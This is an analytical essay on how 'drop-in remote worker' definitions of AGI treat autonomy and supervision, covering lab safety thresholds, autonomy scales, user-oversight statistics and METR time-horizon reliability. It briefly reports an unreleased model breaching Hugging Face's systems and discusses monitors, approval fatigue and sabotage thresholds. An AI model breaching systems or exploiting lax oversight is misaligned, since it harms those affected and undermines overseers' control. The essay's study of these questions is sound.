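The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two such thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High when its effect is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. OpenAI commits not to deploy a High model until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. It also requires safeguards during the development of a Critical model, whether or not it plans to release the model.

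OpenAI's High threshold for AI self-improvement clearly describes an assistant whose work a person checks. It depends on how much the AI helps the researcher, so a model that made frequent mistakes could still qualify if it was fast enough to be worth correcting. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the site AI Lab Watch, accepts the threshold as a reasonable place to start worrying and argues that models below it aren't scary in this category.

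OpenAI's "Critical" level is supposed to mean fully automated AI research, and either of two indicators is enough to meet it. The "leading" indicator is a superhuman research-scientist agent, which strongly suggests an autonomous worker. The "lagging" indicator is a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time it would have taken in 2024, sustained for several months. A company might reach that speed with a huge number of AI assistants whose work people check. Its research would then count as fully automated even though people still reviewed much of it.

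The post *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* criticises the lagging indicator for other reasons, arguing that a fivefold speedup is too permissive, given that Anthropic uses a twofold one, and that OpenAI hasn't defined a generational improvement or "several months". It also notes that self-improvement was the only tracked category with no external evaluators in the safety documentation for GPT-5.5.

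The post proposes instead that OpenAI should halt when METR's 50% time horizon passes two months. The time horizon is the length of tasks that an AI completes half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. One advantage of this limit is that an independent body could measure it. But it would be a lenient test for an autonomous worker, because a system that had just reached it would still fail about half of its two-month projects.

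OpenAI may soon replace these thresholds. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was rewriting the framework in August, after an unreleased model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

### Anthropic's remote-only researcher

For a time, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, included a threshold based on a remote employee. The original version, from September 2023, had a threshold for AI that could copy itself and adapt without human help. In October 2024, Anthropic reduced this to a checkpoint that would prompt further testing, and added a threshold for AI research. A model would reach the new threshold if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic, or if it could dramatically accelerate "effective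 scaling", the combined growth in computing power and in how efficiently algorithms use it.

In March 2025, Anthropic separated the two conditions, making automation of the entry-level researcher AI R&D-4 and dramatic acceleration AI R&D-5. The numbering was confusing because AI R&D-4 required the company's level 3 safeguards and AI R&D-5 required at least its level 4 security. If a model reached AI R&D-4, Anthropic would also have had to make a positive case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing harmful goals of its own.

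AI R&D-4 resembled the drop-in remote worker more closely than any other threshold in the two companies' safety policies, although it covered only the most junior grade of one occupation at one company. An entry-level researcher normally has someone who chooses the project and reviews the results, so an AI might have met the threshold with a person checking its work, even though "fully automate" seems to demand an autonomous worker. The policy didn't settle this point. Anthropic relied partly on surveys of its own staff to judge how close its models were to the threshold.

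Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (February 2026) no longer refers to an entry-level researcher. It sets its threshold at AI that could do all the work of "large, top-tier teams of human researchers" or dramatically speed that work up. The threshold covers fields such as energy, robotics and weapons, but for now Anthropic evaluates only AI research. Its working test was whether a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one.

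In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Mowshowitz described this threshold as the new AI R&D-5 and complained that there was no lower one. Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's leading model, estimated its own speedup at about 9%, compared with the 100% needed. Mowshowitz thought the true figure was higher but still wanted an intermediate threshold. He had a point, since an AI that could do a junior researcher's whole job would be a major change even if it didn't double the pace of progress. Anthropic acknowledged in the policy that earlier or more easily measured thresholds might be sensible.

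Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, describes two ways to cross the threshold. One is full substitution: the models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. The other is dramatic acceleration, which has several conditions:

- Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at double both the rate it would otherwise expect and the fastest sustained rate it has seen without significant help from AI.
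- Automated research or engineering could plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling.
- If the trend continues, even greater acceleration seems likely.

Doubling here means two years of progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a ninefold improvement overall. At double the rate, the improvement in a year would be 81-fold (9 × 9). This is a harder test than doubling researchers' productivity, because twice the effort doesn't necessarily produce twice the progress. Anthropic also clarified in its July revision that the threshold isn't crossed if AI tools merely offset a slowdown from other causes, even if the company depends on them heavily.

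Full substitution requires a great deal of autonomy, since Anthropic would have to be able to do without any of the researchers who now check the models' work. As with the AI Futures Project's milestones, the company could cross the threshold and still keep all its researchers. Dramatic acceleration requires no particular degree of autonomy. METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI. That comes close to meeting the first two conditions, but it doesn't imply that the models could replace the staff. An outsider who knew only that Anthropic had crossed its threshold couldn't tell whether the models could work as autonomous researchers or had just made the human researchers very productive.

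Other parts of the policy address autonomy more directly. Anthropic's regular risk reports must cover any internal model it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. A separate threshold, for AI that could carry out sabotage in high-stakes settings, requires only a "moderate capacity" for autonomous operation. That is reasonable because an AI with broad access to a company's systems could do serious damage long before it could do a researcher's job alone.

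### From definition to product

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI launched Dots, always-on agents in ChatGPT with many of the features Aschenbrenner had described. *OpenAI launches Dots, always-on AI agents in ChatGPT* (Riley, 2026) explains that a user can give a dot a goal and let it work without direction at every step. Each dot has its own cloud computer, can use more than 4,000 apps, learns its owner's preferences from feedback, and communicates through Slack and Microsoft Teams. Dots offer some version of the three advances Aschenbrenner said were missing: onboarding, working for long stretches and using a computer.

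Dots have many restrictions, however. A dot without an assigned task looks for ways to help, but it can only read from its owner's apps and can't send messages or change anything. Actions that might affect accounts or share information have to pass an automatic review, and a monitoring system can stop the agent. Keverenge (2026) reports in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* that users can also set rules that block certain actions or require approval for them. Users must always do some sensitive tasks themselves, such as changing a password.

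One early tester had forgotten to bill a publication. His dot noticed, prepared the invoice and waited for his approval before sending it. It found the problem independently but had no autonomy over the step that affected anyone else. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) tell users to define what a dot "can do on its own" and add that it can bring results back for review. The same dot might therefore file documents autonomously but need approval to send invoices. The automatic review complicates this distinction a little, since an action may be checked without any person seeing it. Riley reports that OpenAI still wants people to check anything important, since dots "can still make mistakes".

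The specialist agents that OpenAI previewed at the same time are closer to new hires. An employer gives each one its own identity and credentials for a single defined job, such as procurement or invoice processing. Customers start with focused pilots, in which OpenAI's engineers help them define what each agent is responsible for, help that employers rarely need with a human recruit. A commenter on Mowshowitz's market had made a similar prediction about the first AI workers.

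## What "unassisted" means when human employees are supervised too

No employee works without help. Somebody gives a new employee access to the firm's systems, explains what to produce, answers questions and checks at least some of the work. A definition of AGI that requires "unaided" machines may therefore require something that no employer would ask of a person.

Such a condition can mean that the AI gets no human help at all (the absolute reading) or that it needs no more help than a person in the same job (the relative reading). Young's market on the full automation of remote jobs uses the absolute reading. The six criteria that Claude 3.7 drafted for Reeves's market use the relative one. So does a commenter on LessWrong, who wanted a drop-in remote worker to do the job with "similar oversight and context as a human contractor". The commenter allowed a lot of help with setup, provided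 the system could work autonomously afterwards.

The relative reading is closer to how employers think, but it depends on which person they have in mind. A contractor usually gets a written brief and a check of the finished work, with little in between, whereas a new graduate may need daily corrections for months. An AI that needed as much attention as the graduate would meet the graduate's standard but not the contractor's. The comparison also shifts over time. Another commenter argued that an AI from late 2025 could have done many of the jobs posted on the freelance site Upwork in 2022. By late 2025, though, customers were trying ChatGPT first and posting only the work it couldn't do. AI could keep falling short of the remaining contractors while taking over more of the work contractors used to do.

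### Six kinds of help

Some kinds of help are much better evidence than others of whether an AI can do a job. Setup is mostly done once, and a firm can reuse it for every copy of the AI. Someone has to tell the AI what the company wants, but a manager who writes ten pages of instructions for an hour's work has already done much of the work. Some questions are also unavoidable. A good worker asks what an odd payment was for, because only a colleague may know, but one who asks how to reconcile a bank account doesn't know the job.

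A human stepping in midway is stronger evidence against independence, since somebody has to watch the work or stay on call. Reviewing the result can mean anything from glancing at a summary to redoing every calculation. Whether a human takes legal responsibility has little to do with the worker's ability. A company's directors answer for its accounts however good the bookkeeper is, and the law could require a human signature on a tax return even if the AI never made a mistake.

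### A bookkeeper's month-end close

At the end of each month, a bookkeeper matches the company's records to its bank statements, enters missing bills, records costs incurred but not yet paid, and explains surprising differences from the budget. Suppose an AI does this for a small firm. The head of accounting gives it a deadline, answers three questions about unusual payments and spends an hour reviewing the accounts, exactly as they did for the human bookkeeper who had the job before. The AI fails the absolute reading because it received answers and a review, but it passes the relative one.

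If the head of accounting also had to restart the AI twice and recheck every balance, the AI would fail on both readings. A different AI might guess what the payments were for and finish the accounts without asking anyone. It would look better on the absolute reading unless someone found a wrong guess, but most firms would prefer the AI that asked. Any of the help below would disqualify an AI on a strict absolute reading, whereas on the relative reading it depends on how much help the AI needs.

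| Kind of help | What a human bookkeeper might get | What would be too much on the relative reading |
|---|---|---|
| Setting up | Software access, last month's files, a few days' training | Fresh training every month for the same accounts |
| Specifying the task | A deadline and a list of reports | Step-by-step instructions for each account |
| Answering questions | A few answers about unusual payments | Answers that were already in the files |
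| Stepping in midway | Occasional help with a problem | Several restarts or corrections in each close |
| Reviewing the result | An hour's check | A recheck of every entry |
| Taking legal responsibility | The directors answer for the accounts | Nothing, since the directors answer for them either way |

Tests of accounting work mostly measure the absolute version. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett et al., 2026) gave nine AI models 160 tasks from ten invented companies, each at a month-end close. The instructions, like a manager's short request, made the expected result clear but left out methods a competent accountant would know. Each model worked alone. The best, Claude Fable 5, met 56.4% of the grading criteria, and no model got more than 2.6% of the tasks completely right in all eight attempts.

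Benchek and colleagues also examined low-scoring attempts by the three best models. Bad reasoning accounted for 59–79% of each model's failures, while trouble finding information or following instructions accounted for about a quarter. Longer instructions would probably not have fixed most of these failures, though a reviewer might have caught some. The results date from July 2026, and the leading companies have released stronger models since.

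The timing of a review can matter as much as its length. Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won't replace you (yet)* describes an earlier test, AccountingBench, in which AI models closed a real software company's books using a year of its data. After the first month, the strongest models' balances were typically within 1% of human accountants' figures, but the models did worse in later months. A manager who reviewed each month's close could have corrected mistakes before they affected the next one.

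Evidence that an AI needs review doesn't settle the relative question either. *FinancialAuditBench* (2026) concludes that leading models can complete substantial portions of an auditor's working papers but can't yet produce work usable "without professional review". Junior auditors would fail that test too, since their seniors routinely review their papers. On the relative reading, the relevant measure is how much review the AI needs compared with a junior auditor.

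The answer also depends on the reviewer. *AI Is Reshaping Accounting Jobs by Doing the “Boring” Stuff* (Murray, 2025) describes research in which accountants who used AI finished monthly statements 7.5 days sooner than those who didn't. Senior accountants stepped in when the system's confidence dropped. Junior staff were more likely to accept its output, even when the system had marked it as uncertain. So the same AI could seem ready for the job in one office but not in another.

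### Rating ability and autonomy separately

Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) leaves autonomy out of its definition of AGI. It rates a system on performance, meaning how well it does a task compared with adults who have the relevant skill, and generality, meaning how wide a range of non-physical tasks it can do that well. A "Competent AGI" matches or beats the median skilled adult at most cognitive tasks. The next levels require the 90th percentile ("Expert"), the 99th ("Exceptional") and performance better than any human's. Morris and colleagues thought Competent AGI was probably the best match for many existing definitions, but they put OpenAI's Charter definition at the Exceptional level.

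"Levels of AGI" rates autonomy on a separate scale from ability. At level 0, people do everything themselves. At levels 1 to 4, the AI serves in turn as a tool, a consultant, a collaborator and an expert that leads the work. At level 5, it is a fully autonomous agent. Greater ability "unlocks" higher levels of autonomy but doesn't determine which one people choose. The paper predicts that level 5 will require at least Exceptional AGI, but a firm that had such a system could still use it as a consultant. The paper compares this to self-driving cars, since learners will still need to practise in cars that don't drive themselves, even when other cars can drive themselves anywhere.

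Morris and colleagues also argue that demonstrating an ability should be enough, whether or not anyone deploys the system, because legal or ethical objections might keep a very capable AI out of use. By this standard, review by the head of accounting wouldn't count against the AI bookkeeper if the accounts were good enough before the review.

The definition still requires some independence, though, because Morris and colleagues consider knowing when to ask for help and being able to learn new tasks prerequisites for generality. Even their fully autonomous agent "knows when to consult humans", so the top of their autonomy scale fits the relative reading better than the absolute one.

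Google DeepMind's follow-up, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), also has no autonomy requirement. It proposes testing ten mental faculties, including memory, reasoning and social cognition. The AI and a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education would get the same instructions and tools. This applies the relative reading to short tests, since neither side gets more help. But Burnell and colleagues say such tests can't replace trying a system in the work it is meant to do. Whoever runs such a trial has to decide how much help the people around the AI should give it.

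### Five roles for the user

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, separate ability and autonomy more sharply. They define autonomy as how far developers have designed an agent to operate without its user's involvement, and they argue that developers can choose this for an agent of any given ability. Their five levels are named after the user's role:

- **Operator:** the user plans and directs the work, and the agent helps on request.
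- **Collaborator:** the user and the agent plan together and divide the work, and the user can take over the agent's share at any time.
- **Consultant:** the agent plans and does the work, asking the user for preferences and feedback along the way.
- **Approver:** the agent involves the user only when it is stuck, needs something like a password, or wants to take a consequential action.
- **Observer:** the user can read the agent's activity logs and press an emergency off-switch, but has no other control.

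The manager of an experienced employee is usually somewhere between a consultant and an approver, while someone training a recruit is closer to a collaborator. The observer role has no real equivalent in an office, because nobody hires a bookkeeper whom they can only watch or dismiss after the first day. A definition of AGI that required this level would demand much more independence than a drop-in worker needs. Feng and colleagues think the risks of agents at this level may outweigh the benefits in most cases, with exceptions such as agents in a sealed simulation or work so complicated that the user's involvement would make it worse.

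However, a lack of autonomy isn't always a design choice. If an AI closes the books correctly only when an accountant corrects it at every step, the accountant is supplying part of the ability. The firm hasn't really chosen to keep a person involved, and the AI doesn't yet have a worker's ability. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) paraphrases a Reddit user who complained that supervising an agent took several times longer than doing the job. Morris and colleagues accept much of this argument. They say that a model that can write code or do mathematics, but isn't reliably correct, does not yet perform well enough for its generality to count.

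The argument is convincing about agents that need constant correction, but weaker about those that need only ordinary review, which people need too. Feng and colleagues suggest telling the two cases apart with an "assisted evaluation". The tester sets a pass rate and first runs the agent with no help. If it falls short, a user starts approving or rejecting its actions, then gives feedback as a consultant would, and becomes more involved until the agent reaches the pass rate. The result is the least human involvement the agent needs to reach that rate. Putting new employees through the same procedure would provide the comparison that the relative reading needs.

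Even then, an hour spent supervising an AI might protect a firm less than an hour spent supervising a person. Mittal and colleagues used 163,487 Reddit posts to identify 23 kinds of failure by AI agents, then asked 73 experienced users about them. The failures users rated most severe were also the ones they considered hardest to notice. These are opinions about described scenarios, so they don't measure how often anyone misses a failure. If the users are right, though, an AI that needed no more review than a human bookkeeper could still be riskier.

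### How much independence users grant

The best data on how much autonomy users allow AI agents come from Anthropic and mostly concern programming. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers millions of interactions, many of them with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, which at the time asked users by default to approve each action. New users let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and people who had used it about 750 times did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is one stretch of work between the user's message and the agent's next stop. Anthropic's explanation is that experienced users had moved from approving every step to watching and stepping in when necessary, much as a manager does with a trusted employee.

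The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1% lasted more than 45 minutes by January 2026, up from under 25 minutes the previous October. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35%). Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%). Human programmers also need much of this help.

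Anthropic also looked at individual actions by agents that its customers had built. A person seemed to be involved in 73% of these actions. Anthropic treats this as an upper limit, because the model that classified the actions sometimes reported human involvement when there was none.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) divides the decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions into planning (what to do) and execution (how to do it). On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions and Claude made about 80% of the execution decisions. In a typical session, each instruction from a novice led to about five actions by Claude, compared with about twelve for an expert in the subject. The expertise didn't have to be in programming, so an accountant who had never used Python but knew exactly which reconciliation rules a program should enforce would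 count as an expert at that task.

Much of the help users give is nominal. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of requests to take an individual action but rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. One of the software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) often approved requests without much thought when rushing to finish something. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi call this "approval fatigue" in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026). They point out that users have to oversee the agent while trying to do their own work, and argue that long reliance on automation erodes the skills they need to oversee it.

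To test how much protection human approval gives, Anthropic showed 1,053 paid testers a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it, whereas an automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers worked in a test environment, so they had less reason to be careful than people with their own code at risk. In August 2026, Anthropic began making automated checks the default on several of its plans. An agent under such checks gets less human help, but another AI system still supervises it. Whether it counts as unassisted depends on whether a definition rules out all help or only human help.

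These figures cover one company's customers, and programmers can often test an agent's work by running it. Anthropic calls it an open question whether other fields will adopt agents in the same way. Checking an agent's work in law, medicine or finance may take significant effort, so people in those fields could be slower to trust agents.

### Whether the worker image leads developers astray

Comparing AI with an employee may encourage companies to build more independent systems than their customers need. A LessWrong commenter raised this objection to Aschenbrenner's drop-in worker. The commenter preferred an AI somewhere between a tool and a colleague, and suggested that a collection of narrower services might be safer. Another commenter added that companies create roles because they expect people to fill them, so a role is a poor guide to what a company needs. The small firm in the bookkeeping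 example needs correct accounts every month. It could get them without anything resembling a bookkeeper, by using software that matches payments continuously and sends the doubtful ones to the head of accounting.

Feng and colleagues give the objection some support. They write that "more autonomy does not simply mean a better agent", and they suspect that research concentrates on automating tasks partly because the usual tests score only what agents complete alone. Mitchell and colleagues complain that developers judge agents mainly by speed, accuracy and how much work they do, and treat human oversight as a separate matter. Neither argument shows that the image of a worker is to blame, since companies would want to sell labor-saving systems whatever they called them.

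Users also seem to want agents to work fairly independently. A practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* said that following an agent too closely turned its user into "more of a maintainer of AI". But users mainly give agents independence in execution. They make most of the planning decisions themselves and reject many of Claude's plans, so an agent that also chose its own projects might not suit them.

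Taking the comparison with an employee seriously could also make developers more cautious. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends relaxing approval requirements as an agent demonstrates its reliability, much as employers do with a recruit on probation, so that the agent's autonomy is "earned rather than granted by default".

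## How reliable an unsupervised worker must be

How reliable an agent like Aschenbrenner's must be to work alone for weeks depends partly on the kind of work it does. Suppose an AI does twenty two-hour tasks a week and gets each one right 95% of the time. If the tasks are separate, such as answering questions from twenty customers, one customer a week gets a bad answer on average. If the tasks are steps in a single project, and any wrong step ruins it, the AI finishes the week's project only 36% of the time (0.95^20). It would finish a four-week project less than 2% of the time.

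Most remote jobs include both separate tasks and long projects. The 90% success rate proposed for Reeves's market might be tolerable in a job made up only of separate tasks, but it would be far too low for each step of a long project.

### How METR measures long tasks

METR's time horizons are the best-known attempt to measure how long a task an AI can complete. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do a set of tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length. If nobody succeeds, or nobody tries, a researcher estimates the length. Each AI model attempts each task several times and passes or fails. METR then fits a curve to the results:

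P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, and h is the 50% horizon, the task length at which P(t) is 50%. A higher slope β means success falls more steeply as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the task length at which P(t) is 80%.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 20 November 2026) updated METR's results. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites The Information, the update found that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. METR's headline figures are for a 50% success rate, so this presumably means that the models succeed about half the time on tasks that take a person about 40 hours.

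The 80% horizon is much shorter than the 50% horizon. In May, METR published an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* argues that the 80% horizon is more useful for deciding how much work to hand over without review. The 80% horizon was a quarter of the 50% horizon for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, and about a tenth for Claude Opus 4.6, released a year later. If those ratios still apply, a model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours would have an 80% horizon of between 4 and 10 hours.

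METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that these horizons measure task difficulty, not how long an AI can work alone, since agents usually finish a task several times faster than people. The human times come from people with no background in the project, so a two-hour task is two hours' work for a new hire or freelancer and may take an experienced employee much less. The tasks are also tidier than most office work, since they are well specified, can be scored automatically, and rarely involve dealing with other people. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

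Long tasks are especially hard to measure. In May, METR warned that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable with the tasks it then had. METR (2026) estimated in a March note that 80% of individual human times fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' guesses within a factor of four. The longest tasks in the set therefore probably include some whose lengths were overestimated, which inflates the horizons of the best models.

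Because the horizons come from a fitted curve, a few failures on trivial tasks can also move a model's headline horizon by hours, which matters when comparing two models. Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, but it occasionally failed very short tasks. When METR changed the data so that the model passed every task under 15 minutes, the 50% horizon fell to 9 hours, even though the altered record was strictly better. Without the failures on short tasks, the best-fitting curve was steeper, which lowered the 50% horizon and almost doubled the 80% one.

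The rate at which time horizons grow is more certain than their length. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the human times in several ways and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10%, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

### A constant rate of failure

A 50% horizon of a week is a long way from a worker who can be left alone for a week. To work out how far, one needs a rule for how success changes with length. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed the simplest one available: an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of the task, measured in human working time. Success then decays as a radioactive material does:

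P(t) = 0.5^(t/T)

T is the 50% horizon, which becomes the agent's half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work has a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's. Ord explained this by treating a long task as a series of subtasks, where failing any one fails the whole task. That would also mean agents rarely recover from their mistakes.

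Solving the formula for T gives the horizon needed for any target success rate: T = t × ln(0.5) / ln(P). A 90% chance of completing a 40-hour week of work requires a horizon of 40 × 0.693 / 0.105, or about 263 hours. A 99% chance requires about 2,760 hours, well over a year of full-time work.

| Length of the project | 50% horizon needed for 80% success | For 90% success | For 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
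| One day (8 hours) | 25 hours | 53 hours | 552 hours |
| One week (40 hours) | 124 hours | 263 hours | 2,760 hours |
| Four weeks (160 hours) | 497 hours | 1,053 hours | 11,000 hours |

By this rule, a model with a 40-hour horizon would finish a four-week project about 6% of the time. An employer who wanted a 90% success rate could give it tasks of up to about six hours. For 99%, the limit would be about 35 minutes.

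The gap may still close fairly soon. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, going from 40 hours to 263 would take about ten months (2.7 doublings), and reaching 2,760 hours would take about 22 months. When Ord wrote, the doubling time was seven months, and he expected 99% success at a given length to arrive roughly four years after 50% success. These estimates apply to tasks like METR's and assume that Ord's rule is right.

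Andrej Karpathy, who used to lead Tesla's work on self-driving software, said in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that each further "nine" of reliability (going from 90% to 99%, then to 99.9%) takes about as much work as the last, and that his team had got through only two or three in about five years. Ord's model has the same pattern. At high success rates, each extra nine requires a horizon ten times longer, which takes 3.3 doublings however many nines the agent already has. Those doublings took nearly two years at the old pace and take about one year at the new one.

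Karpathy's comparison with self-driving cars probably overstates how reliable an office worker must be, because many office mistakes can be fixed with an apology and an hour's work, while a car that makes one serious mistake in a thousand trips is dangerous. But the comparison explains why an impressive demonstration is weak evidence of how soon a system can work unsupervised.

### Does the failure rate stay constant?

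Ord offered the model as a rough first approximation and thought it fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own curve. He noticed one exception. The human testers succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so a constant failure rate would leave them at about 6% on twelve-hour tasks, but they were still above 20%. Perhaps people were better at repairing earlier mistakes, or perhaps the group contained strong and weak testers, and the strong ones accounted for most of the successes on long tasks.

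In February 2026 Ord changed his mind about AI too, and now thought that agents' failure rates "systematically decline as the task goes on". He drew on work by Fergus Hamilton, who fitted a curve with a shape parameter that equals 1 when the failure rate is constant and is below 1 when the rate falls. Hamilton estimated this parameter at 0.6 to 0.9 for the leading models and about 0.37 for people.

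If failures bunch towards the beginning of a task, an AI will finish long projects more often than the constant-rate model predicts for the same 50% horizon, but it will also fail short tasks more often. On METR's curve with a slope of 1, which is about right for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an AI with a 40-hour horizon would finish a four-week project 20% of the time, instead of Ord's 6%. To finish a one-week project 99% of the time, however, it would need a horizon of 3,960 hours instead of 2,760.

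Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, argues that a horizon curve can't show that an agent's failure rate falls during a task, because some tasks are harder than others of the same length. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of its tasks and 100 hours on the rest. It would succeed on 75% of one-hour tasks. A constant failure rate based on that result would predict about 5% success on ten-hour tasks, but the agent would succeed on 47%, because it would still complete nearly all the easier tasks. Its failure rate would seem to fall as tasks got longer, even though it was constant within each task.

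Zhao avoids this problem by looking at repeated attempts at the same task. If the failure rate is constant, passing a one-hour task twice is exactly as hard as passing a two-hour task once, whatever the mix of easy and hard tasks. In METR's data, the leading models pass both attempts more often than a constant rate would predict. For the typical leading model, passing a task twice is only as hard as passing a task 1.3 to 1.4 times as long once. On Zhao's assumptions, this suggests that the failure rate rises during a task, the opposite of what Ord had concluded.

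The result is fragile. In METR's older set of tasks, it held for all five leading models when Zhao compared runs launched at different times. In the newer set it held for three of five, and it disappeared when he used only tasks that people had completed under timed conditions. The result might also arise because the difficulty of tasks for AI grows faster than the time people need to complete them, rather than because agents get worse as they go along. Distinguishing these explanations would take experiments on the same task cut to several lengths, which METR's data don't include.

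The overall failure rate has clearly fallen. Under Ord's model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 59 minutes and about a 1.2% chance of failing in each minute of human work. A model with a 40-hour horizon has about a 1.7% chance of failing in each hour.

The type of task matters at least as much as its length. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that difficulty for AI barely rises between two-minute and 30-minute tasks, then climbs steadily. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. METR's November update also included tasks that require judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes one in which models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs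 useful.

Records of real work suggest that reliable horizons outside the test set are very short. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts based on METR's trend with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about their own use of AI. An extrapolation for September 2026 gave an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's internal figure (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes).

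The comparison isn't entirely fair to METR, because the 26.7 hours is a reconstruction from a different index of ability. Naam also discusses the objection that some of the tasks people hand over at work may be impossible. But the OpenAI figures are a useful test of Ord's model. In October 2026 OpenAI's agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Under Ord's model, their half-life should therefore be a little under three hours and their 80% horizon nearly an hour, which is far longer than the twelve minutes. This is probably because the agents struggle with some kinds of work whatever the length of the task. OpenAI reported success rates of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves its models to users.

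### Long projects as chains of shorter tasks

Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, argued in March 2026 on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that none of these enormous horizons is necessary. Nobody can usefully divide an hour of debugging among several people, because each step depends on everything before it. A month-long project divides fairly well, and companies nearly always split a project that takes years of labor into milestones for different people. She suggested that very few tasks are intrinsically a year long, and that most year-long tasks are collections of tasks lasting a few weeks.

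If that is largely true, agents that could consistently do 80-hour tasks might keep a project of any size going indefinitely. Some agents would spend their working week as managers, dividing up the goal. Others would do the resulting tasks, and all would keep records good enough that no single agent had to understand the whole project.

"Consistently" requires high reliability on each piece of work, because a six-month project contains thirteen 80-hour pieces. An agent that does each piece properly 90% of the time completes the project 25% of the time, and at 99% it completes the project 88% of the time. Under Ord's model, 99% success on an 80-hour task requires a 50% horizon of about 5,500 hours. Dividing a project into pieces improves these odds only if each piece is tested, and redone if it failed, before the next agent builds on it.

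The argument also depends on nearly perfect handovers. Suppose each of the twelve handovers has a 2% chance of losing something essential, such as the reason the team rejected an obvious design. The chance of finishing the project then drops from 88% to 69%. People cope with poor records partly because they can ask whoever did the work. An agent starting afresh has only what its predecessor wrote down, and its predecessor had to guess what would matter later.

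In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) doubted that splitting a long project into pieces for agents would fully work. Even well-documented projects benefit when everyone has a sense of the larger aim, and dividing a six-month project cleanly enough that no one needs that sense might take two months. But agents are cheap and patient, so they could keep far more thorough records than any human team would tolerate. She thought the approach might work surprisingly well for a surprisingly large class of software projects. She had some evidence for this, since agents had already completed precisely specified jobs, such as writing a compiler, that would take a person weeks or months.

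METR's tests of newer models suggest that the manager's part is the weak one. In June, METR (2026) gave Claude Mythos 5 some of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved several that no public model METR had previously tested could solve. It still sometimes misread subtle instructions, and on an open-ended research task it made poor choices about which measures of success to pursue and which information to prioritise. METR concluded that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. METR (2026) found Claude Mythos 5.2 substantially better than Fable 5.1, an earlier Anthropic model, on tasks with checkable answers, but still thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research. If an agent picks the wrong measure of success when it divides up a project, all the other agents will work toward the wrong goal, however reliable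 they are.

### The same average, different workers

Two AIs with the same success rate can need very different amounts of supervision. One might always succeed at half of its tasks and always fail at the rest, while another might have a 50% chance of succeeding at any task. An employer could learn which tasks the first AI can do and let it do them unsupervised, but would have to check everything the second produced.

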